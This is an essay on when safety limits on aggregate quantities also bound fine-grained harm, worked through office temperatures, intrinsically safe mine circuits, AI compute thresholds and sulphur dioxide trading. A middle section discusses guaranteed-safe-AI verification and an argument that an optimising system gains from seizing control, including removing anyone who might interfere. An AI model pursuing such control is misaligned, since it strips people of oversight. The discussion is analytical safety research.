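# When a safety bound on coarse variables also limits the fine-grained states beneath them

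## What a coarse safety bound says about the states beneath it

A coarse safety bound is a limit on a simplified description of a system, such as an average, a total or the state of a computer model. Regulators and engineers use these bounds because they can't measure or calculate everything. For example, a regulator caps the total emissions of many factories, and the makers of MRI scanners limit the average heating of a patient's whole body. The harm usually occurs at a finer level than the limit describes, such as in the streets beside one factory or in a small patch of tissue that heats faster than the rest.

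A bound on the aggregate protects people only if it also restricts those finer details, and it usually does so only when some further fact about the system holds. Sometimes that fact follows from physics, but sometimes it is an assumption about how people will run the system, which can become false without any change in the aggregate.

### The fibre test

An office building has a row of ten rooms, and its only rule about heat is that their mean temperature must not exceed 22 degrees Celsius. The *fine-grained state* x is a full description of the system, including details the rule doesn't cover. Here it is the list of ten temperatures. A *coarse map* φ computes a *coarse variable* y = φ(x) from the fine-grained state and discards the other information in x. Here y is the mean temperature. A *harm function* h assigns each fine-grained state a number that is higher for worse states. People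 work in all ten rooms and the danger is overheating, so h(x) is the temperature of the hottest room.

Many states can have the same mean. Ten rooms at 22 degrees have a mean of 22, and so do nine rooms at 20 and one at 40. The set of all fine-grained states with the same coarse value y is called the *fibre* of y. The term comes from mathematics, and *Split-Flows* (2025), a paper on molecular simulation, uses it for all the detailed configurations of a molecule that share one simplified representative.

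The *worst-case harm* of a coarse value is the largest harm anywhere in its fibre:

H(y) = sup { h(x) : φ(x) = y }

Here sup, short for supremum, means the smallest number that no h(x) in the fibre exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. Let c be the highest acceptable harm. The bound *transfers* to the fine-grained states exactly when H(y) ≤ c for every y that the rule permits. No permitted state can then do more harm than c. If the inequality fails for any permitted y, the fibre of that y contains a state that obeys the rule but does unacceptable harm.

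Computer scientists developed a similar test for verifying chip designs too large to search state by state. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) merges many concrete states of a design into one abstract state. A formula "respects" the merging if it has the same truth value in all the concrete states behind any one abstract state. This condition is stricter than transfer, which allows a forbidden fibre to contain both harmful and harmless states as long as every permitted fibre is free of unacceptable harm.

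### The ten rooms worked out

If ten rooms have a mean temperature of at most 22, their temperatures add up to at most 220. The hottest room can therefore reach 220 minus the sum of the other nine, so its maximum depends on how cold those nine can get.

If temperatures can be arbitrarily low, a limit on the mean puts no limit on the hottest room. With nine rooms at −100 degrees and the tenth at 1,120, the mean is still 22. (Absolute zero would in principle cap the tenth room at about 2,678 degrees, which is too hot to protect anyone.) Lowering the permitted mean to 10, or even −50, still leaves the worst-case harm infinite.

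If no room can fall below 0, the hottest can reach 220, since the other nine could all be at 0. If no room can fall below 18, the other nine add up to at least 9 × 18 = 162, so the hottest can reach at most 220 − 162 = 58.

We can replace the floor with the assumption that neighbouring rooms differ by at most 1 degree. If the hottest room is at M degrees, a room k places away is at least M − k degrees. The limit on M is highest when the hottest room is at one end of the row, because the distances to the other rooms then have their largest sum, 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The temperatures therefore add up to at least 10M − 45. Since their total is also at most 220, M is at most 26.5. In that worst case, the temperatures fall by 1 degree per room, from 26.5 to 17.5. If the hottest room is one of the two in the middle, the distances add up to only 25 and M is at most 24.5.

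A second summary figure can also limit the hottest room's temperature. Suppose the building's monitoring system also keeps the standard deviation of the ten temperatures, their typical distance from the mean, at or below 1 degree. If the hottest room is d degrees above the mean, the other nine are a total of d degrees below it, and their squared distances add up to at least d²/9. All ten squared distances add up to at most 10. So d² + d²/9 ≤ 10, which means d ≤ 3 and the hottest room is at most 25 degrees.

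The same arithmetic for a row of a hundred rooms shows how differently these conditions age as a system grows.

| Known about the rooms, besides a mean of at most 22 | Hottest of 10 rooms | Hottest of 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; temperatures may be negative | no limit | no limit |
| None below 0 | 220 | 2,200 |
| None below 18 | 58 | 418 |
| Neighbours differ by at most 1 | 26.5 | 71.5 |
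| Standard deviation at most 1 | 25 | about 32 |

None of the facts in the left-hand column follows from the mean. A minimum of 18 degrees might come from a thermostat in every room, and small differences between neighbouring rooms from thin walls that let heat through. Somebody has to check each fact in the actual building, and a tenant who insulates one wall can break the one-degree condition without changing the mean.

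The test also works backwards, from an acceptable level of harm to the coarse limit that ensures it is not exceeded. Suppose no one should work in more than 30 degrees. If neighbours are within 1 degree of each other, the worst case is the mean plus 4.5, so a mean of up to 25.5 is safe and the rule of 22 is stricter than necessary. With only a floor of 18, the worst case is ten times the mean minus 162, and the limit would have to drop to 19.2. With a floor of 0, it would have to drop to 3, which would make the building safe but too cold to work in. Weak knowledge of the details therefore reduces the performance that a safe limit allows.

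### Two ways to pass

One way to pass the test is to limit how much harm varies within a fibre, the set of fine-grained states that share a coarse value. Suppose the harm is the heating bill and every room loses heat at the same rate per degree. The bill then depends only on the mean temperature, so a bound on the mean also bounds the bill, however hot any one room is. The other way is to limit which states in the fibre the system can reach, as the floor and the thin walls do.

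A single inequality covers both. Choose any reference state x₀ in the fibre whose harm is known. Let D be the greatest distance from x₀ to any state in the fibre that the system can reach. Let L be the *Lipschitz constant* of the harm, the largest ratio of a change in harm to the change in state that causes it. Then

H(y) ≤ h(x₀) + L × D

In the room example, the distance between two states is the largest temperature change in any single room. The hottest temperature cannot change by more than this distance, so L is 1. The reference state has all ten rooms at 22 degrees. With a floor of 18 degrees, the farthest reachable state is 36 degrees away, so the inequality bounds the hottest temperature at 22 + 36 = 58 degrees. If neighbouring rooms must instead be within 1 degree of each other, the farthest state is 4.5 degrees away and the bound is 26.5 degrees. Both bounds are exact, but in general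 the inequality can overestimate because the farthest state need not be the most harmful one.

The claim that L is small concerns how harm arises, so for heat in a body, physiologists would need to support it. Engineers must establish that D is small from the system's construction and surroundings, since D depends on what the system can do. If either factor is zero, the other can take any finite value.

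### Bounds at one moment and bounds over time

The calculations so far concern a single moment. If a sensor measures the mean continuously and something enforces the limit at every instant, it is enough to apply the same test at every instant. We call this *static transfer*.

Often, though, nobody enforces the limit directly. An engineer runs a coarse model forward, sees that the coarse variable stays within its limit, and concludes that the real system will too. That conclusion requires *dynamic transfer*, which means that the way the system changes must be consistent with the coarse description. Suppose each of the ten rooms has its own heater, which adds 4 degrees in an hour if the room is below 19 and otherwise stays off, and ignore heat losses. A coarse model might have the heating off whenever the mean is above 19, so that a mean of 22 stays at 22. This is correct if all ten rooms are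 at 22. If one room is at 58 and nine are at 18, the mean is also 22 and satisfies the rule, but nine heaters switch on and an hour later the mean is 25.6, which breaks the rule.

Write f for the change that the detailed system undergoes in one step. A coarse model g predicts the coarse variable exactly when

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

for every state x that can occur, so that all states in one fibre move to the same new fibre. Heat exchange between neighbouring rooms passes this condition, since it leaves the total unchanged. Uniform heat loss passes too. If every room loses a tenth of its difference from the outdoor temperature each hour, so does the mean. *Sufficient Conditions for Coarse-Graining Evolutionary Dynamics* treats the same question for populations that change by repeated selection and variation. Where the condition holds, one can follow the coarse effect of many steps through the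 coarse "quotient" system alone. The paper defines the property relative to a region of states, and the rooms show why that matters. As long as every room is above 19 degrees the heaters stay off and the coarse model is exact, so the argument also has to establish that the system never leaves that region.

When the condition fails, a modeller can keep the coarse description by letting it allow several outcomes. In the abstract model of Clarke and colleagues, one abstract state can step to another whenever some concrete state behind the first can step to one behind the second. For the rooms, with a floor of 18, a mean of 22 could lead to 22, 22.4 and so on up to 25.6, depending on how many heaters run. Such a model is a *sound abstraction*, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the detailed system, and possibly more. Clarke and colleagues prove that if a requirement covering all possible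 runs holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the real design, provided that each basic statement in the requirement has the same truth value in all the concrete states merged into one abstract state.

An alarm in the coarse model may be false for the real system. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the real step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The abstract model then contains a run in which the light never returns to red, though the real light always does. They check whether the real design can reproduce each alarm and, if it cannot, they split the abstract state responsible and try again. Finding the coarsest split that removes a false alarm is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they use a good split that may not be the coarsest.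 On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two existing checkers had been unable to verify, three rounds of splitting exposed a subtle error. A coarse model with the right distinctions can evidently be enough to find an error in a real design, though this one was digital and its designers had a complete description of it.

A third possibility is that the coarse model is slightly wrong at every step. Suppose a leaky window adds up to 0.2 degrees of error to the predicted mean each hour. If the building also loses a tenth of any excess each hour, earlier errors shrink and the accumulated error never exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 degrees. Keeping the predicted mean at 20 would then keep the actual mean within a limit of 22. If existing errors instead grew by a tenth each hour, the accumulated error could reach about 3 degrees after ten hours and nearly 18 after a day.

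Researchers who train world models from data hope to control this error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that are open to formal analysis, and cites earlier work on learning them with measurable abstraction error. A guarantee would require a bound on the error over every reachable state in each fibre. An error measured only on the states in the data is weaker evidence.

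### Why rare states matter once something optimises

Worst cases are often very unlikely. If no room is below 18 degrees, the mean is 22, and every arrangement in that fibre is equally likely, the expected temperature of the hottest room is about 29.7 degrees, against a worst case of 58. The gap of about 28 degrees is the *slack*, the difference between the expected harm at a coarse value and the worst harm that value permits. Only about one arrangement in 195,000 has a room above 50 degrees.

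Standard measures of what a coarse description leaves out do not detect this gap. *Split-Flows* measures information loss by how far the actual distribution over a fibre is from uniform. This suits its purpose, since molecular modellers mostly want averages over a fibre. In the example, the distribution is uniform, so the information loss is zero even though the slack is 28 degrees.

An *optimiser* is any process, such as a person, a market or a computer program, that searches for actions scoring well on a stated objective. Suppose a tenant grows tropical plants in the end room and programs the heating to make that room as warm as possible within the rules. The program will choose 58 degrees at the first attempt, so how rarely that arrangement arises by chance no longer affects how often it occurs. Even a program that only drew 200,000 arrangements at random and kept the one with the hottest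 room would more likely than not find a room above 50 degrees.

The objective of the tenant's program doesn't include the comfort of the person who works in the end room. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in his 2014 comment *Of myths and moonshine*. When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

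The word "often" matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is plausible when the objective calls for unusual values and much less obvious when it calls for ordinary ones. Its example is a system that makes widgets. Told to make as many as possible, the system gains from ever more control over the world. Told to make 15, it can apparently just run an efficient factory. But chance events disturb production, and if the score is minus the squared distance from 15, the expected score splits into two parts:

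E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where v is the number of widgets, E denotes an expected value and var the variance. An ordinary factory with the right average output takes care of the last term. The variance term keeps rewarding steadier production, and so spare capacity, control over suppliers and the removal of anyone who might interfere. In the office building, a program with a similar score for holding the mean at 22 would do better with the windows locked, whatever that did to the air.

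The post offers an argument but no experiment. The strength of the incentive depends on how much effort and resources control takes. Giving a perfect score to anything from 14 to 16 widgets would weaken the incentive but not remove it, since more control would still raise the chance of staying in that range. Some objectives also discourage harm. For example, a program that saves fuel may have no reason to overheat any room. Knowing the objective can therefore partly replace a worst-case bound, but this is fragile because the next tenant may want something else.

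The same problem arises when choosing a safety rule for an AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that a measurable proxy for harm may match human judgement well in normal situations but diverge from it when the proxy is optimised. This is Goodhart's law, which several groups have since studied formally. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues conclude that a safety rule may need to be highly accurate when it governs a system that is good at planning.

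### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For every state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system complies with the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not, and either result holds relative to the world model. These guarantees are appealing because testing can miss a failure that an adversary or an unfamiliar situation later brings out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme of this kind. According to Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026,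 *Safeguarded AI*, the applications start with cybersecurity, and international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

The states of such a world model are coarse values, so a proof about them leaves open whether the fine-grained states beneath them are also safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space may make verification more tractable and some specifications easier to express, possibly with less accurate predictions. Their definition asks the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate the range of those effects. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is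 about 37 per cent. The bound is only as reliable as ε, which has to hold for the states that the AI system itself brings about. An error rate estimated under ordinary conditions can be far too low for a system whose search leads it to states where the model is wrong.

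## Energy limits on circuits in explosive atmospheres, and compute limits on AI

Some electrical sensors have to work in air that contains flammable gas, for example in coal mines and refineries. Their wires can break or touch, which can cause a spark. Engineers can't predict where or when that will happen, but they can limit the energy in the circuit so that no spark it produces under a specified set of faults will ignite the gas. They call this *intrinsic safety*.

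The coarse variables here are a few electrical quantities, such as the highest voltage and the stored energy. The fine-grained state includes the position of every wire and when each contact opens, and the harm is an ignition. Conservation of energy connects the two levels, because a spark can't release energy that the circuit neither stored nor received. Governments have since set thresholds on another physical resource, the computation used to train an AI model, but no similar physical law connects that resource to harm.

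### The signal bells at Senghenydd

On 14 October 1913, an explosion at the Universal Colliery in Senghenydd, South Wales, killed 439 men and boys, and a rescuer died soon afterwards. To signal the engine houses, miners there rang an electric bell by touching two bare wires together or bridging them with a knife or file. According to the Northern Mine Research Society's *Universal. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire. 14th. October, 1913*, each bell ran on six to nine dry cells of about 1.5 volts each, or at most about 13.5 volts in total. Every signal made sparks at the wires and inside the bell.

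Nobody established the cause for certain. Richard Redmayne, the Chief Inspector of Mines, led the inquiry and thought that falls of rock had released a large volume of gas. He wrote that the only apparent means of ignition were sparks from the signalling apparatus or from the falling rock. Lawyers for the owners argued that the signal sparks were too weak. Redmayne had no reasonable doubt that sparks from an electric bell had caused an explosion at the Bedwas colliery a year earlier, so he was astonished that the managers had taken the risk.

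The dispute was about how much energy a spark needs to ignite gas, and experiments soon produced evidence against the owners' argument. Thornton (1915), in *A New Battery Signalling Bell*, judged that tests by R. V. Wheeler for the Home Office had shown the danger beyond reasonable doubt. He also gave a formula in which the energy of the spark at a breaking contact depends on the current and the bell's coils but not directly on the voltage, so a low-voltage battery can make a dangerous spark. The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916) reported that the flash at bare signal wires could ignite gas in most cases. These findings make the bells a credible cause of the Senghenydd explosion, but they can't rule out the falling rock.

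Hutcheon (1982), in *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)*, traces the technique to the work on mine signalling that followed the disaster. The first certificate for use above ground came in 1936 and the first formal standard in 1945, but the technique became established only in the 1960s.

### The energy budget

Two kinds of component store electrical energy. A capacitor with capacitance C, charged to a voltage V, stores

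E = ½CV²

and a coil with inductance L, carrying a current I, stores

E = ½LI²

The second formula is Thornton's. A coil resists sudden changes in its current, so when a contact opens, the coil releases its stored energy into the gap.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive atmospheres, Part 11* (2008) reproduces the 2006 edition of the international standard, IEC 60079-11. There is a newer edition, IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), but the older text sets out the method in full. It defines three levels of protection. At the strictest, "ia", the circuit must not ignite the gas even with two faults in its components. Level "ib" allows for one such fault, and level "ic" covers normal operation only. Normal operation includes cutting, shorting or earthing the external cable.

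Designers also apply a safety factor, usually 1.5. For a capacitor, they assume 1.5 times the real voltage and therefore 2.25 times the real energy. The factor drops to 1 for the two-fault case at level "ia" and for all of level "ic".

The power supply often sits outside the dangerous area and feeds a device inside it. A safety barrier between them contains diodes that limit the voltage and a resistor that limits the current. Different companies may make the supply and the device, so each lists its product's limits on a label and the installer compares them. The table applies the usual rules to two imaginary products from the standard's sample labels.

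| Quantity | Rule | Supply | Device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | supply's maximum ≤ device's limit | 36 V | 28 V | fails |
| Current | supply's maximum ≤ device's limit | 100 mA | 250 mA | passes |
| Power | supply's maximum ≤ device's limit | 0.9 W | 1.3 W | passes |
| Capacitance | device plus cable ≤ supply's limit | 0.31 µF | 0.0012 µF | passes if the cable adds less than about 0.309 µF |
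| Inductance | device plus cable ≤ supply's limit | 15 mH | 0.01 mH | passes if the cable adds less than 14.99 mH |

Each product could be safe with other suitable equipment, but an installer must not connect these two because the supply's voltage is too high for the other product. The cable also affects safety, since a long one stores energy.

### How much energy is too much?

A 0.1-microfarad capacitor charged to 25 volts stores ½ × 0.0000001 × 25² joules, or about 31 microjoules. Whether this is safe depends on the gas and on how the spark forms.

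The standard has one set of limits in units of energy, which cap how much energy a protective circuit may let through after a fault before it cuts off the supply. The cap is 20 microjoules for the apparatus group that engineers test with hydrogen and 260 microjoules for the group they test with methane. Judged by these caps, our capacitor would be acceptable in methane but not in hydrogen.

For capacitors, however, the standard has a separate table based on many spark tests. At 25 volts, it allows 0.4 microfarads in hydrogen without a safety factor and 0.11 with the factor of 1.5. Our capacitor therefore narrowly passes for hydrogen. It passes easily for methane, where the corresponding limits are 11.5 and 4.25 microfarads.

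The hydrogen limit of 0.4 microfarads corresponds to 125 microjoules, about six times the cut-off limit. Part of a capacitor's energy heats the wires and metal contacts, so the gas doesn't receive all of it. The share the gas receives also varies with voltage. At 12 volts, the table allows 8.4 microfarads in hydrogen without a safety factor, which corresponds to about 605 microjoules.

Stored energy is thus also a coarse variable, whose fibre contains different combinations of voltage and capacitance. A small capacitor at a high voltage can hold as much energy as a large one at a low voltage but be more likely to ignite the gas. A designer who knew only the energy would have to assume the worst combination. Treating voltage and capacitance separately lets the designer store more energy where the tests support it.

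Another worked case in the standard shows that a capacitor's safety depends on the rest of the circuit as well as on the energy it stores. A 30-volt battery charges a 10-microfarad capacitor in a mine. The capacitor stores 4,500 microjoules and fails the assessment, because the limit at that voltage, with the safety factor, is 3 microfarads. The designer can use a smaller capacitor, lower the battery voltage to 17.3 volts, or put a 5.6-ohm resistor in series with the capacitor. The resistor leaves the stored energy unchanged, but it slows the discharge and turns part of the energy into heat away from the spark.

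### Why the budget holds for every arrangement

Let E_stored be the sum of the energies in all the capacitors and coils, P the highest power that the supply can deliver, and t the duration of the spark. Then

E_spark ≤ E_stored + P × t

The inequality holds wherever the wire breaks and however the loose ends touch, because no part of a sum of nonnegative amounts can exceed the total. It doesn't depend on how likely an arrangement is, so even a saboteur who searches for the worst way to rearrange the wires can't get more energy into a spark than the right-hand side allows, as long as the energy sources and protective components are left alone.

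But conservation protects people only when the total is small enough. In the ten-room office, absolute zero also limited how hot the hottest room could get, but that limit was too high to protect anyone. An intrinsically safe circuit stores so little energy that even a spark that receives all of it won't ignite the gas.

The term P × t needs separate treatment because it grows as long as the spark lasts. A 0.9-watt supply delivers 20 microjoules in about 22 microseconds. For longer sparks, engineers rely on tests that show which combinations of voltage and current ignite the gas. They also limit power and surface temperature, because a weak current can slowly heat a small component until its surface ignites the gas without a spark.

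In the standard test, tungsten wires sweep across a cadmium disc, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit, in a chamber filled with the most easily ignited mixture of the test gas and air. For a direct-current circuit, the wire holder makes 400 turns, and the circuit fails if there is a single ignition. If the turns are independent, a pass gives 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of ignition per turn is below about 0.75 per cent. Much of the assurance therefore comes from running the test at 1.5 times the real voltage or current. The test device also varies in sensitivity, and according to the standard, a circuit that satisfies the tables may still cause an ignition in the device.

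### Counting every source

The inequality protects people only if E_stored includes all the stored energy and P includes all the supplied power. In the mine example, the battery feeds the capacitor through a 10,000-ohm resistor, which limits the current to 3 milliamperes. The supply alone passes with a safety factor of more than 100. But the capacitor charges within about half a second and can then release its energy all at once, a danger that an engineer who checked only the supply would miss.

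Wiring diagrams don't identify every source of energy. A piezoelectric crystal produces a voltage when struck, so dropping an instrument that contains one can charge it. Testers hit the apparatus, measure the voltage and calculate the stored energy, which must not exceed 50 microjoules for hydrogen or 1,500 for methane.

Two energy sources that are each safe alone can also be unsafe together. Energy from a capacitor can add to the supply that feeds a coil, so when a circuit contains substantial amounts of both capacitance and inductance, one permitted method is to halve the usual limit for each. The safe current also depends on the shape of the supply's output. The tables are based on a battery in series with a plain resistor, and with some electronic supplies the safe current may be only a fifth of the value read from the ignition curves.

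The calculations also assume that certain components don't fail. Under the standard, a suitably built resistor counts as "infallible", meaning that particular failures are so improbable that designers may ignore them. In one of the standard's examples, a 300-ohm resistor limits the current from a 20-volt battery. The supply passes only if the resistor is infallible, because a single fault could bypass an ordinary one and the supply would no longer be intrinsically safe. This assumption rests on probability, so it fails if someone deliberately bridges the resistor with a wire.

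A later interpretation sheet, IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2024), rules out relying on a resettable fuse to limit current to prevent spark ignition, because the fuse has to heat up before it restricts the current, and a spark can occur sooner. The Bureau of Indian Standards' list of changes for the newer Indian edition allows brief excursions above the stated voltages and currents. Designers need not take these excursions into account, so the values on the label are not quite absolute limits.

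### The trigger and the explosion

The energy of an explosion comes mostly from the gas. A cubic metre of air containing 8.3 per cent methane, the mixture in the standard test, releases roughly 3 million joules when it burns. That is about ten billion times the 260 microjoules that the standard allows a cut-off circuit to let through in methane.

CEP Magazine's *Process Safety Beacon* (2013) describes how the gas explosion at Senghenydd raised a cloud of coal dust, which ignited and raised more dust, so the explosions continued through the mine. If a regulator had allowed circuits to store one joule, reasoning that this is too little to hurt a miner, the limit would have been nearly 4,000 times the cut-off figure. The limit has to stay below the energy that starts the reaction, however large the explosion that follows.

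That trigger level depends on the surroundings. To build in a safety factor of 1.5 for hydrogen, testers can add oxygen to the mixture instead of raising the current. The test device's calibration current then falls from about 30 to about 20 milliamperes, so the energy in the coil falls by more than half. A circuit that is safe in ordinary air could ignite hydrogen after an oxygen leak, without any change to the circuit.

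### Compute limits on AI

Computation is also a physical resource, since every arithmetic operation takes time on a chip and uses electricity. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore work out an upper limit on the size of its training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities high enough to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The threshold determines which developers face this scrutiny but doesn't limit how much computation they may use.

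For a compute limit on AI, the coarse variable is the number of operations used in training. The fine-grained state is the finished model, with billions of numerical parameters, and the harm is any that the model causes or helps someone cause. The fibre of 10²⁵ operations contains every model that any training method could produce with that many operations, including methods nobody has invented yet. A compute limit would transfer only if capability per operation had a maximum across all these models, and no conservation law sets one.

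Compute does limit some tasks. Suppose an attacker has to guess a 128-bit encryption key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if each operation tested one key, the attacker would have only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of finding the right one in 10²⁵ operations. But this assumes the attacker can only guess. A flaw in the encryption could provide a shortcut, and improvements in AI training consist largely of finding shortcuts.

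*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, describes one such improvement. It concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 nevertheless did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations, by contrast, had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Continuing that trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training for GPT-5.

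Epoch AI's explanation concerns the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of data. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour and skills. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, but it calls the figure rough because it had limited data and the reduction varies with the benchmark.

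A tenfold saving in pre-training compute can take a model below the EU's threshold without changing its capabilities. Suppose a developer once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and a hundredth of that for post-training. With the saving, the same performance takes 5 × 10²⁴ plus 5 × 10²³ operations, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ in total.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a real example of this problem. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its pre-training covered around 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

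As with the circuits, it also matters what is counted. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

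A large model can also generate training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one. If a regulator leaves it out, the small model starts with capabilities that came from compute outside its own total, much like a capacitor that somebody charged elsewhere and carried into the mine. Even a complete count would leave out the resources the model can use after release, such as other people's computers.

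The case for a compute threshold is that it is a useful first filter. Regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists, but can test its capabilities only afterwards. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so the threshold spares most developers the paperwork. Models trained with more compute also still tend to be better when the methods are similar. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training.

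A compute threshold can flag a large model that isn't especially capable, which creates some unnecessary work for its developer. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used far more compute than most leading models but didn't clearly outperform the best of them on benchmarks. Missing a capable model below the threshold is a more serious mistake. Regulators can catch such models only by testing smaller models directly or by lowering the threshold as methods improve. To keep up with a tenfold gain in efficiency, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations, where it would cover many more developers.

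## Pollution caps and trading limits: bounds on sums

A cap on a country's total emissions also limits each polluter's emissions, because no part can exceed the total as long as none is negative. Designers of intrinsically safe circuits use the same arithmetic, but regulators usually can't make the total small enough to be harmless wherever it ends up. The harm therefore depends on how polluters divide the total among themselves.

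The best-known example is the Acid Rain Program, which the US Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants to half their 1980 level. The government gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one where cuts were expensive. The law limited the national total and left the location of the emissions largely to the market.

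The coarse variable is total emissions in tons, and the fine-grained state is the list of each plant's emissions. Congress was mainly worried about acid rain, which damages lakes, soils and forests. Researchers later found that the larger benefit was to human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles in the air that cause heart and lung disease.

### A cap on tons and a bound on harm

Let eᵢ be the emissions of plant i and C the cap, so that e₁ + e₂ + … ≤ C. Suppose that each ton from plant i does an amount of harm wᵢ, which is never negative. The total harm is

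h = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Now replace every weight with the largest one, w_max. Since no plant can emit less than nothing, this can't make the sum smaller, so

h ≤ w_max × C

The bound is exact if the plant with the largest weight can emit the whole total. For example, suppose two plants share a cap of 10 tons, one in a desert with a weight of 1 and one upwind of a city with a weight of 5. If they use the whole cap, the harm can be anything from 10, when the desert plant emits everything, to 50, when the city plant does. A regulator who knows only that the plants obey the cap can't guarantee a bound lower than 50.

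The cap therefore transfers if 50 is acceptable. If people can accept at most 30, the regulator has to lower the cap to 6 or find out more about where the emissions go.

The weights depend on the type of harm. A plant upwind of sensitive lakes has a large weight for acid rain but may have a small one for human health if few people live nearby. The same cap limits both kinds of harm, but the worst arrangement of emissions for lakes may not be the worst for people.

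To estimate the weights for health, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, used a model called AP2. It contains a large table in which each entry, T(k, m), is the rise in fine particles at place m caused by one more ton from plant k. Multiplying each entry by the number of people at m and by the added risk of death per person gives the expected deaths at that place. Adding up the places gives the weight of plant k:

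w(k) = Σ T(k, m) × population(m) × added risk × value of a life

The value of a life, $6 million in 2000 prices, is an accounting figure used to convert deaths into money. The formula treats harm as proportional to emissions. If a second ton did more damage than the first, w_max would have to be the greatest harm any single ton could do at any level of pollution.

Plants could also save unused allowances for later years but couldn't borrow from future ones. Their total emissions since the start of the programme could therefore never exceed the allowances issued since then, although emissions in one year could exceed that year's allowances. In 2002 the plants legally emitted about 10.2 million tons, well above the cap of 8.95 million that the law set for 2010. The limit for a single year is the annual cap plus any allowances saved from earlier years.

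### Trading moved emissions towards people

Chan and colleagues made two comparisons for 2002, and the results look contradictory until one sees which plants each comparison includes.

They first studied 761 older coal-fired generating units. They modelled which coal each unit would buy and whether it would install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. They then calculated what the same units would have done under a uniform limit on emissions per unit of fuel energy that kept their total emissions the same. Trading saved about $200 million in 1995 prices, or about 20 per cent of the units' compliance costs. Forecasts made before this phase of the programme had put the annual savings at $784 million to $1.92 billion. Trading also slightly reduced health damage, by $170 million and 25 deaths.

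But these 761 units emitted about 7 million tons that year, while their own allowances covered only 5 million. They had bought about two-thirds of the extra allowances they needed from other plants. Both sides of the comparison include the full 7 million tons, so the comparison can't show the effect of those purchases.

The other comparison covers every plant in the programme. In a hypothetical "no-trade" case, each unit emits its own allocation, plus any saved allowances it actually used that year. Total emissions are 10.2 million tons with or without trading, so only their location differs. In this comparison, trading raised the health damage by $2.1 billion, which corresponds to 386 more deaths. Chan and colleagues put the increase at $2.4 billion in the working-paper version, but that figure is in 2000 prices, and inflation explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

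The increase is 1.8 per cent of total damage of about $120 billion. In the formula, trading raised the average weight of a ton from about $11,550 to $11,750. As Chan and colleagues warn, comparing the $2.1 billion increase in damage with the $200 million in savings does not show that trading did more harm than good. The damage figure covers all plants, while the savings figure covers only 761 units and leaves out, among other things, the benefit of saving allowances for later.

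Most American low-sulphur coal comes from western mines, so switching to it is cheap in the West and expensive in the East, where the railways have to carry it much farther. The East also has more people, so the plants where cutting emissions was most expensive tended to be the ones whose emissions did the most harm. These plants bought allowances from plants west of the Mississippi, which moved emissions east, where they did more harm.

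Suppose each of the two plants has five allowances, so the harm starts at 5 + 25 = 30. Cutting a ton costs $100 at the desert plant and $400 at the city plant. If the city plant buys three allowances from the desert plant, the companies together save $900, but the harm rises to 2 + 40 = 42. If the costs were reversed, the desert plant would buy three allowances and the harm would fall to 8 + 10 = 18. In both cases the companies seek the cheapest arrangement, and the health of people in the city doesn't affect the price.

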